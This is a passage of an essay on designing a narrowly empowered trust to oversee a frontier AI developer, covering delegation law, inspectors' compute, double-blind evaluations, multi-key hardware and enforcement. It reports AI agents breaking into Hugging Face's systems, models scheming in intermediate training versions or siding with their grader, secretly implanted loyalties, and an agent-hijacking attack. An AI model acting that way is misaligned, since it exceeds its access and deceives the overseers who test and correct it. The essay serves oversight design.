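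After the financial crisis, an EU regulation of 2012 let the European Securities and Markets Authority restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to strike the power down. The court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, recommended annulling it because it went beyond harmonising the internal market, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013). He also saw a need to balance the usefulness of agencies against the danger that they would become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power", a phrase that appears in European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014).

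The judges upheld the power in January 2014 because of the conditions around it:

- ESMA may act only against a threat to the markets or to financial stability that national authorities haven't dealt with or can't, as Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, explains.
- It must consider whether the measure significantly addresses the threat or helps national authorities to monitor it, and whether any damage to market efficiency is out of proportion to the benefit. Courthouse News quotes the full list of factors.
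- It must review each measure at least every three months.
- A court can review what it does.

Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, quotes the conclusion that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review" and so complied with Meroni. The Meroni test was therefore officially unchanged, but deciding whether a falling market threatens the whole financial system takes much more judgement than applying a fixed rate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) rests on conditions that limit ESMA's discretion, which is a looser requirement than having almost no discretion.

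The judges also noted that the Brussels bodies were private, whereas EU legislators had created ESMA. A trust over a single company looks more like the Brussels bodies. Neither ruling binds such a trust, but its founders can use the distinction. The inspectorate, which runs listed tests, can have the kind of power that Meroni allowed. The council can't work from a checklist, because it has to judge whether a fault is bad enough to hold up a release. Its power should look like ESMA's, with a stated trigger, a list of factors to weigh, a time limit and an appeal.

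### A test in four steps

These cases, together with least privilege, suggest a test that founders could apply to one organ at a time:

1. Name the organ and state its function as a task, with a standard for completing it.
2. List the sets of powers that would let the organ perform the task, and choose the weakest.
3. For each power in that set, ask whether another body can supply it on request. If one can, give the organ a right to ask and leave the power where it is.
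4. Put a cap and a duration on whatever the organ receives, and give somebody else a way to withdraw it.

The inspectorate, for example, requests a data centre. It must run forty listed tests on each model before release and report within six weeks. It could use its own machines, rent them or borrow them for each set of tests, and borrowing gives it the least power. At the third step, a university or public computing centre could lend the machines. The fourth step limits the loan to the compute that the forty tests need and ends it when the inspectors file their report. The lender can cut them off sooner if they run anything else.

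The third step needs care because a supplier can refuse, which was the majority's worry in 1949. A developer that lends machines to its own inspectors can watch the tests and claim a shortage of machines when one is going badly. There should therefore be more than one supplier, and none should have a stake in the result. If each of three suppliers is independently unavailable one time in five, all three are unavailable in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. The figure would be higher if the three had a common reason to refuse, such as a large contract with the developer. If no suitable supplier exists, the organ may have to hold the power itself, which makes the fourth step more important.

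When founders decide how long a power lasts, the default matters. A power that lasts until somebody revokes it will remain after it is no longer needed if everyone is too busy to revoke it. Under the 2012 regulation, an ESMA measure instead expires after three months unless ESMA renews it. The person who can withdraw or renew a power should also sit outside the organ that uses it. ESMA renews its own measures, a weakness that a trust's founders needn't copy.

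### The test applied to the four-organ trust

| Organ and task | Compute | Coercive force | External action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council: decide, within a time limit, whether each release may go ahead | None beyond office computers | None; a court can enforce a refusal | May authorise one kind of lawsuit, to enforce its own decisions |
| Inspectorate: run the listed tests on each model and report | Borrowed for each set of tests, up to a cap, until it files the report | None; if the developer denies access, the inspectors tell the council, which can withhold consent | None; the tests run on a closed network |
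| Review panel: decide appeals from the file and a hearing | Borrowed for one repeat of a disputed test | None; its rulings bind the council under the charter | None, except to choose outside testers for the repeat |
| Secretariat: keep the records and run the office | Ordinary storage for files | None | Contracts of listed kinds, such as for staff, premises and an accountant; files the lawsuits that the council authorises |

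When a developer complains that inspectors botched a test, the review panel may be unable to tell from the file who is right. The inspectorate could repeat the test on request, but it has an interest in getting the same result again, so it fails as a supplier at the third step. The panel therefore needs a way to have other people run the test on borrowed machines. One repeat per appeal is enough, and the panel doesn't need its own laboratory staff.

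The secretariat has the most modest task but deals with outsiders the most, because it signs contracts such as the office lease. A general power to sign contracts would also let it rent a data centre, so the table allows it to sign only listed kinds of contract. The secretariat also files lawsuits, but only with authorisation from the council, which has no staff to run them.

No organ gets coercive force, because a court or another organ can supply what each task needs. The trust as a whole therefore depends on outsiders. If the courts are slow or the lenders lose interest, it will do its work badly. Its founders have to accept that risk in exchange for a trust that can't do much harm alone.

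### Functions that are too broad

The test starts from the function, so whoever drafts the function largely controls the result. If the charter told the inspectorate to "prevent catastrophe", the inspectors could follow all four steps honestly and conclude that they need a small armed force.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% / (1 + x), where x is the number of units of compute the inspectors use for tests and defences. The chance is 2% with no compute, 1% with one unit, 0.2% with nine and 0.02% with 99, but it never reaches zero. If the inspectors' function is to "prevent" a catastrophe, and "prevent" means rule out, no amount of compute is enough. If it means make as unlikely as possible, they need every unit they can get. If their function is instead to "test each model before release", and there are forty tests that take one unit each, they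 need forty units and no more.

The same reasoning applies to the other two powers. A rival developer's data centre might cause a catastrophe, so an inspectorate with a duty to prevent one could argue for raiding it or breaking into its network. It could also argue for lobbying governments. None of these actions would help it run the forty tests.

Judges can sometimes narrow a function that a charter states too broadly. In the WHO case, they warned that the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing if an organisation could take up any question that affected its objectives. To interpret the WHO's catch-all function, they could compare it with 21 narrower ones and with the duties of other UN bodies. A judge who had only "prevent catastrophe" to interpret would have little to compare it with, and might well read the trust's powers as broadly as Marshall read those of Congress.

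Functions should be stated as tasks rather than aims. A task is something an organ does, and an outsider can check whether it has been done, while an aim is a condition of the world that many things contribute to. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's similar distinction between structures built around a process and structures built around a goal, and wants AI governance to be built around a process.

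Ball also lists safeguards that a governance system should encourage developers to adopt. Some are tasks that a charter could use almost unchanged, such as giving models to the government for security tests before deployment. But the list also includes research on aligning and controlling AI models, which could occupy any number of data centres for decades. A drafter can therefore write what looks like a task but is as open-ended as an aim. One way to catch this is to ask two people to list, separately, the powers the function needs. The wording is too loose if one lists a few borrowed machines and the other lists a research institute.

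An oversight trust still needs an overall aim, such as the four-organ trust's aim of keeping dangerous models from release. The charter can require the organs to use their powers only for this aim, without giving them any new powers to pursue it. The council could then refuse a release because the model is dangerous, but not because a trustee dislikes the company's politics. It also couldn't cite the danger as a reason to acquire a data centre.

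Tasks do leave gaps. "Test each model before release" doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only inside the company, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during training and evaluation. It's also becoming unclear what "each model" means. Ball notes that developers already change their models almost weekly and may soon have models that learn continuously. An inspectorate that spends six weeks on each version would never catch up. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, but "oversee the company" is closer to an aim than a task.

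A narrower fix is to list the events that trigger a test. The list would include release and the first internal use of a model above a stated level of capability. It could also include any update that changes the model's results on a short screening test by more than a set amount. The founders will still miss something. When they do, the trust should ask openly for the missing power, as Hackworth thought the UN should, and someone outside the organ that would gain the power should decide whether to grant it.

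Amending the charter takes time, and a dangerous model might cause harm before the amendment passes. Marshall's argument for reading powers widely is most persuasive here. The charter could partly address this problem by letting an outside body, such as a court, grant a missing power for thirty days while the amendment goes through. The inspectors could then borrow machines to test an unforeseen kind of system, but they would have to return the machines if the amendment failed.

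## Compute for testing and verification

The inspectorate in the four-organ trust can borrow compute up to a cap, and the right cap varies greatly with the task. Testing a finished model takes little compute by the industry's standards, but checking how the developer trained it can take as much as training another model.

### How much compute the tasks need

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every active parameter. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that the model learned in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a particular token. A set of tests therefore takes about

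F = 2PD

operations, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. Suppose the developer's model has a trillion active parameters and the inspectorate's forty tests use 10 billion tokens in total. The tests then take 2 × 10^12 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^22 operations. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter.

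The table below shows how many chips several tasks would need. It assumes that the inspectors have six weeks and that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. The task sizes are illustrative.

| Task | Operations | Chips needed for six weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the forty tests on the finished model | 2 × 10^22 | 14 |
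| Run them on twenty intermediate versions of the model | 4 × 10^23 | 280 |
| Train a copy on another 100 million tokens as part of a test | 6 × 10^20 | Less than 1 |
| Read 1.3 billion tokens of logs with a smaller model (100 billion active parameters) | 2.6 × 10^20 | Less than 1 |
| Re-run 1% of a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^24 | 3,400 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too small in practice. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a terabyte, so holding the model alone takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Generating text also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. But the last row is 250 times the first, and no plausible correction closes that gap. The earlier formula N = C/c, with c at 10^14 operations a second per copy, gives 56 copies of the model on fourteen chips and nearly 14,000 copies on 3,400 chips.

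The second row is there because a model can behave worse halfway through training than at the end. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, expects scheming (covertly working against the developer) to appear in intermediate versions and no longer be visible by release. In one Apollo experiment, testers further trained versions of an OpenAI model on invented documents, then gave them a scenario about breaking a promise. A late version sided with whatever would grade its answer, against the developer's preferences, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

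That experiment needed a little training, so inspectors couldn't run it on machines that can't be used for training at all. Capping the amount of training inspectors can do would be more workable than banning it.

### Re-running part of a training run

Suppose the developer claims that it never trained its model on hacking exercises. The inspectors could check by repeating some of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint and of the data it used in between, so that it can't alter the record later.
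2. The inspectors pick some intervals at random.
3. They load the checkpoint from the start of each interval, repeat the training on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

The results rarely match exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspectors have to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer could try to hide small changes inside it.

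A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is five times the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. Repeating 1% of it takes 5 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used to train GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10^25 operations, four times as much as the check. The 3,400 chips that could do the check in six weeks could therefore do a training run of that size in 24 weeks. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a fairly common assumption, then after two years the inspectors could use the same chips to train an equally capable model in less than three weeks.

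Inspectors who hold a developer's model file might not need to train a model from scratch, either. If retraining the developer's model to obey the trust took 1% of the original compute, the invented figure used in the earlier example, they could do it in the same six weeks.

So it matters whether the inspectors need 1%. Suppose the developer has falsified a fraction f of the run's 10,000 intervals. If the inspectors re-run k intervals, the probability that they find at least one falsified interval is about 1 − (1 − f)^k.

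| Intervals falsified | Chance of detection if inspectors re-run 10 (0.1%) | Chance if they re-run 100 (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Neither amount would reliably find a single interval in which somebody trained the model to have a secret loyalty. Inspectors would be more likely to find that by reading the training data or testing the model. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the run, checking 30 intervals would catch it about 96% of the time, with a third of the compute. The inspectorate's cap therefore depends on which lies the founders want it to catch, and if they don't know, they should start with the smaller amount.

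### Reading logs with AI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated. According to MINT Research, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts.

If each transcript had a million tokens (an invented figure), one person working full-time would need about thirty years to read them all. An AI model could read them using about a hundredth of the compute that the forty tests take. The investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they called "significantly worse" than those of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt,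 wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

More compute would help the inspectors somewhat. They could have several models read every transcript and then look at the places where the models disagree. But models with similar training may overlook the same things, so skilled people still have to read a random sample. The shortage of such readers limits how much extra compute can help.

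### Where the machines could be

| Arrangement | Who could cut it off | Who could misuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust owns the hardware | Nobody quickly, apart from a court or the electricity supplier | The trust, which could train or run models for its own ends |
| The trust borrows compute at the developer's site | The developer | The developer, which could watch the tests or tamper with them |
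| The trust rents from a third party's cloud | The cloud company, or the developer if it withholds the model | The trust, if it can rent more than the cap; the cloud company, if it can copy the model |
| The trust uses machines that run only approved tests | The host, or either party by withholding approval | Whoever controls the system that checks what is running |

Owning hardware is the most dependable arrangement, and owning fourteen chips is fairly harmless. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, fourteen would cost $420,000 and 3,400 would cost about $100 million. An inspectorate could reasonably own a few machines for building and rehearsing its tests and borrow everything else. But if each version of the charter raises the number it may own, the trust will end up with a data centre, so the founders should have someone outside the inspectorate set that limit.

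Testing a model on a third party's cloud denies the developer access to the machines, but it requires the developer to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable file. Developers hardly ever agree to this. A technical report summarised by MINT Research describes no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to keep test questions secret. Instead, evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's own machines, where the developer could read them and train its next model on the answers.

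In August 2026, Google and several partners tried a way round this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights of Google's Gemini model and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Both sides put their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Software from the nonprofit OpenMined managed the submissions and approvals, and the enclave ran only after both sides had approved the code.

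Neither side wanted to show the other all of its code. The engineers broke the code into small units and restricted the hidden ones to an approved list of operations, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator could then approve hidden code without reading it, knowing that the code could not send the questions out. The hardware was capable of training a model, but the agreed code did not allow it, and the hardware provided a signed statement that no other code was running.

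MINT Research also lists shortcomings. Some of Google's code didn't fit the scheme, so nobody could fully inspect it, and AVERI accepted that. Google's own services sign and check the statement about what is running, so an evaluator still has to trust Google. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest of its family, which fitted on a single H100. Nvidia measured a slowdown of less than 5% from encryption. Most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review, which should get cheaper with practice.

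The pilot is an advance on its predecessor. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried the method in 2024 with GPT-2, a public model from 2019, so there was nothing secret to protect. For the four-organ trust, this fourth arrangement looks best for the forty tests. It's less suitable for re-running training, which would require thousands of encrypted chips working together, or for exploratory work where inspectors don't know what they'll run next.

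### What evaluators get at present

Most outside evaluators already rely on compute provided by AI developers. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens to use models on their machines. AVERI also refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models. Evaluators with such policies can still be unable to work if developers withdraw this support.

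Government evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and continued testing after the release. Its team found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, creating an attack that worked about half the time. This kind of testing requires access and skill more than computing power.

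Evaluators began to get internal access to AI companies in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), including the raw text of the models' reasoning before they answer. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's.

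Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

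Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (how its parts fit together). Nobody can independently re-run an interval of training without the architecture, so METR can't do that check under these terms, however many chips it has.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI promises them the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

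This is close to the borrowed compute of the four-organ trust, with a stated task and an end date, except that the lender is the company under test. The restrictions on access have attracted more criticism than the amount of compute:

- OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones reports.
- Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
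- Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo may also tell readers what it couldn't examine and how redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz seems right that the assessors are good choices doing valuable work, but that the terms don't meet the September promise.

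Most evaluators now have fewer powers than their function requires. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources. For now, the founders of a trust should worry more about securing access for its inspectors than about what the inspectors might do with spare compute.

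Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a common fund, an idea that Miles Brundage of AVERI has also raised. The fund could hold hardware as well as money. Developers would contribute computing time to a pool that somebody else allocates, so no developer could cut off its own inspectors.

### Machines that need several keys

A trust can have blocking power over compute without owning any. In the simplest version, a machine starts only when several people have each supplied a key. Cryptographers can split a key into, say, nine shares so that any six can unlock the machine but five cannot. The trust could hold one or more of the shares, which would let it help prevent a run but never start one by itself.

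Sastry and colleagues listed three mechanisms of this general kind in 2024. Multiparty control would require several parties to agree to a risky training run. Remote enforcement would use hardware that someone can restrict from a distance. The third mechanism would physically limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but tests can run on small groups of chips. Slow connections between the groups would therefore hinder training while keeping the machine useful for testing. However, engineers are getting better at training over slow connections, which would weaken this limit.

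All three were proposals, and the paper's authors differed widely on which were desirable. A mechanism that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a competitor's, and the paper lists concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. Engineers have built something more modest so far. The double-blind pilot required approval from two parties, but it covered one test on one chip, and neither side could fully check some of the code. Its engineers name encrypted clusters of many chips as the next milestone. A charter written today could require dual approval for small tests, but its drafters couldn't sensibly assume that the same mechanism will work on a frontier training run.

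### The case for an overseer that holds the compute

Some proposals would give the overseer most frontier compute. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, for example, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) to gather this compute into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there.

Its advocates doubt that inspectors can find AI work that a state wants to hide. Developers can increasingly spread training across many sites, and they can spread out the running of a finished model even more easily. States have hidden larger operations. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly running a bioweapons network of about 40,000 people. If no state can tell whether its rivals are cheating, every state has a reason to race. An organization that holds the machines can see what they're doing without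 searching for them.

The proposal also tries to guard against the organization itself. Member states could monitor its facilities and stop dangerous work there, through measures ranging from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, unilateral intervention. The IOCCR could in turn restrict a state's access to compute and models. Its procedures would at first resemble those of the European Coal and Steel Community, whose executive lost the Meroni case.

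*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research group Forethought, tentatively favours a gentler design with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. A near-monopoly would give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments, and shared control would make it harder for any one country to become a dictatorship with superintelligent AI. The design follows the example of Intelsat, the international satellite organization.

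The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and votes would be proportional to equity, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but couldn't vote. If they bought all of it and votes were counted on the remaining 77%, the United States would have 52/77 = 67.5% of the votes, enough to meet the first condition alone, but it would still need the consent of five other founders.

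Two physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock the weights.

If any of the nine founders could use the kill switches alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given period, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. A government that seized the data centres on its own soil might also disconnect the switches. Splitting the weights protects them in storage, but somebody has to decrypt them to run the model. Unless that happens inside sealed hardware, the first authorised use creates a copy that one country could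 take.

Neither design strictly breaks the rule of functional necessity, because an organization whose function is to run the world's frontier compute needs that compute. The disagreement is about whether any organization should have that function. If dispersed AI work is impossible to verify, the case for concentrating it is strong, and an inspectorate with fourteen borrowed chips would not be an adequate substitute. Forethought itself names concentration of power as one of its main hesitations.

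But the argument doesn't apply to a trust that oversees a single company, because giving that trust a data centre would neither end a race between states nor reveal anyone's hidden training runs. The most useful parts of both designs, the shared keys and the switches held by several parties, work just as well when the overseer doesn't own a data centre.

### If the developer collapses

Suppose the developer in the four-organ trust goes bankrupt. Its most dangerous asset, the model, is a file of a terabyte or two that fits on one disk. The administrator who winds up the company will normally want the best price for its creditors, and the highest bidder may be someone who would fail any safety check. Hospitals and other customers may still depend on the model.

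The collapse also removes one of the two parties to dual consent. If the charter doesn't say who takes the developer's place, either nobody can authorise anything or the trust decides alone. The founders should name a replacement in advance, such as a person appointed by a court. The replacement would take over the developer's half of the decision and have no connection to the trust.

If the trust held the weights in the meantime, it could rent machines to run them, even with no compute of its own. The four-step test gives a better answer. The task is to keep the file intact and unused until somebody decides whether to sell it, run it or delete it, which takes only secure storage. Two or three custodians could each store an encrypted copy, while seven other people or institutions hold shares of the key. The trust would hold one share.

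To work out how many shares should be required to open the file, suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed.

| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to open it | Chance that too few are available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

Five looks better for a model that could do serious harm, since a delay is usually less damaging than a theft. Four might be better if hospitals need the model running again by Monday. The true risks would be higher than these if the holders all came from the same few companies.

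Someone other than the trust should run the service for existing customers, because serving millions of people takes far more compute than the forty tests. Another company could run the model for ninety days under contract, on sealed hardware if possible, while the council kept its veto.

Nobody could be sure that deletion was complete, because former employees or a cloud company's backups might still have a copy. Destroying the official copy would also destroy evidence and make it harder to study a stolen copy if one turned up. Storing an encrypted disk costs very little, so I would be inclined to keep the official copy if its security didn't weaken with age and its keyholders didn't lose interest.

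The charter could have a court review the arrangement every year, replace any keyholders who have dropped out, and decide whether to keep the file. The trust should also arrange some compute with a third party well before the developer is in trouble. If the developer fails, the trust will lose any machines it borrowed at the developer's site, but the inspectors will still have to test whatever a buyer wants to release.

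## Deciding without the means to compel

If the council in the four-organ trust refuses consent to a release and the developer releases the model anyway, the council has no one to enforce its refusal. This is deliberate under functional necessity, because courts and other public bodies can supply force when the trust needs it, but the arrangement works only if they do so.

### Force, law and the off-switch

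Coercive force can be physical or legal. Legal compulsion works through penalties that a state enforces. A subpoena demands documents under threat of punishment, a fine takes money, and a seizure takes property. If someone resists for long enough, the state usually resorts to physical force, for example by sending bailiffs to a company that never pays its fines.

Remote disabling is harder to classify. Suppose the trust can send a coded signal that makes the chips in the developer's data centre stop working. It could then shut down the machines without anyone entering the building and without a judge's approval.

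The switch leaves a developer less choice than a fine does, because a company can pay a fine and carry on, but it can't carry on with disabled machines. One could argue that the switch is still only a veto, since the developer agreed to install the chips and the trust can use the signal only to stop them. But the earlier agreement doesn't change this much. Someone who signs a car loan agrees to repossession, and a lender who later repossesses the car still takes it against their will.

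Car loans also suggest where to draw the line between blocking an action and forcing a change. Some American lenders fit cars with a device that can prevent the engine from starting after a missed payment. This is unpleasant for the driver, but much less dangerous than cutting the engine on a motorway. Similarly, a trust that withholds a code needed to begin a training run blocks the run. If it shuts down a model that hospitals are using, it forces a change on the developer and the hospitals, whatever the charter calls it.

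Codes that expire fall between a veto and an off-switch. A code that covers a whole two-month training run is close to a veto, while one that the developer must renew every hour is in effect an off-switch. A cautious charter would classify any means of stopping a running system as coercive force. The trust could still hold one share of a switch under multi-party control, but not the whole switch.

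### Judgment without force

The classic defence of a body that decides but can't compel is *Federalist No. 78* (1788), one of the essays Alexander Hamilton wrote to win support for the proposed US Constitution. He argued that Congress would control the money and the president would control armed force, while judges would have "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment" and would need the executive's help even to put their rulings into effect.

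Hamilton treated this weakness as a reason to trust judges. A branch that can't act alone is the least dangerous to people's rights, so the Constitution could safely let its members keep their posts during good behaviour. But he also warned that liberty would have everything to fear if the judges joined forces with either of the other branches. By the same reasoning, a trust's lack of force is much less reassuring if the trust is allied with a government.

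The Supreme Court has sometimes bound people who commanded far more force than it did. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. On 2 June the court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. Truman commanded the armed forces and thought the ruling badly wrong, but he gave the mills back at once. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

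Georgia, by contrast, did not comply with a Supreme Court ruling in 1832. It had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. The Court held that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia kept Worcester in prison, and President Jackson did nothing to free him. The governor released him in January 1833, after Worcester agreed to drop his case.

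The court had much the same powers in both cases. But Truman would have faced a hostile Congress and press if he had kept the mills, while Georgia's politicians answered to voters who wanted the Cherokees' land. To predict whether a developer will obey their council, founders should therefore consider who would object if the developer refused, as well as what the charter says.

### Inspectors who depend on states

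The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, applies the same division of labour to nuclear inspections:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities to the agency.
2. Inspectors check the declaration, using measurements, seals and cameras.
3. If they find a breach, the director general passes their report to the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.
4. The board can call on the state to put things right, and reports the breach to the UN Security Council.
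5. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the proposal.

The agency can withdraw its technical help and suspend a state's membership rights, but it can't fine anyone or enter a site by force.

North Korea was an early test of this model. In 1992 the agency's measurements suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two more sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the board reported it to the Security Council in April. The council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States then froze the country's plutonium production for about eight years, and inspectors monitored the freeze.

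North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. The board reported the country again in February 2003, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, a few days after the first North Korean nuclear test. The inspectors had detected the problem more than thirteen years before that test. Their finding helped bring about a useful freeze, but the states that could have enforced it permanently couldn't agree on how.

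Iran is the current test of how the IAEA fares without the means to compel. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency has had no access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before the strikes it had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb, but it no longer knows where that uranium is.

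The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran blames the attackers for the disruption. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). A deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

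An army would not necessarily help the agency inspect. Iran has been through two rounds of bombing, and the inspectors know less than they did before. The bombing may still have slowed the nuclear programme, since Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that Grossi saw no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged facilities. An overseer that calls for force may lose information, because the other side has little reason to admit inspectors who might be choosing targets.

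### Two drafts for an AI agency

Two related drafts apply this kind of arrangement to AI. Both would ban the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) accompanies a 2025 book on the danger and would create an International Superintelligence Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shares much of the treaty's wording but relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Both drafts carry a warning that their writers aren't experts in international law.

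Both would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the 5 × 10^26 run discussed earlier. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

| Question | Draft treaty | MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets policy? | A Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus |
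| Who approves the inspection of a suspected site? | An Executive Council of 15 states, by majority | The Executive Council, by consensus |
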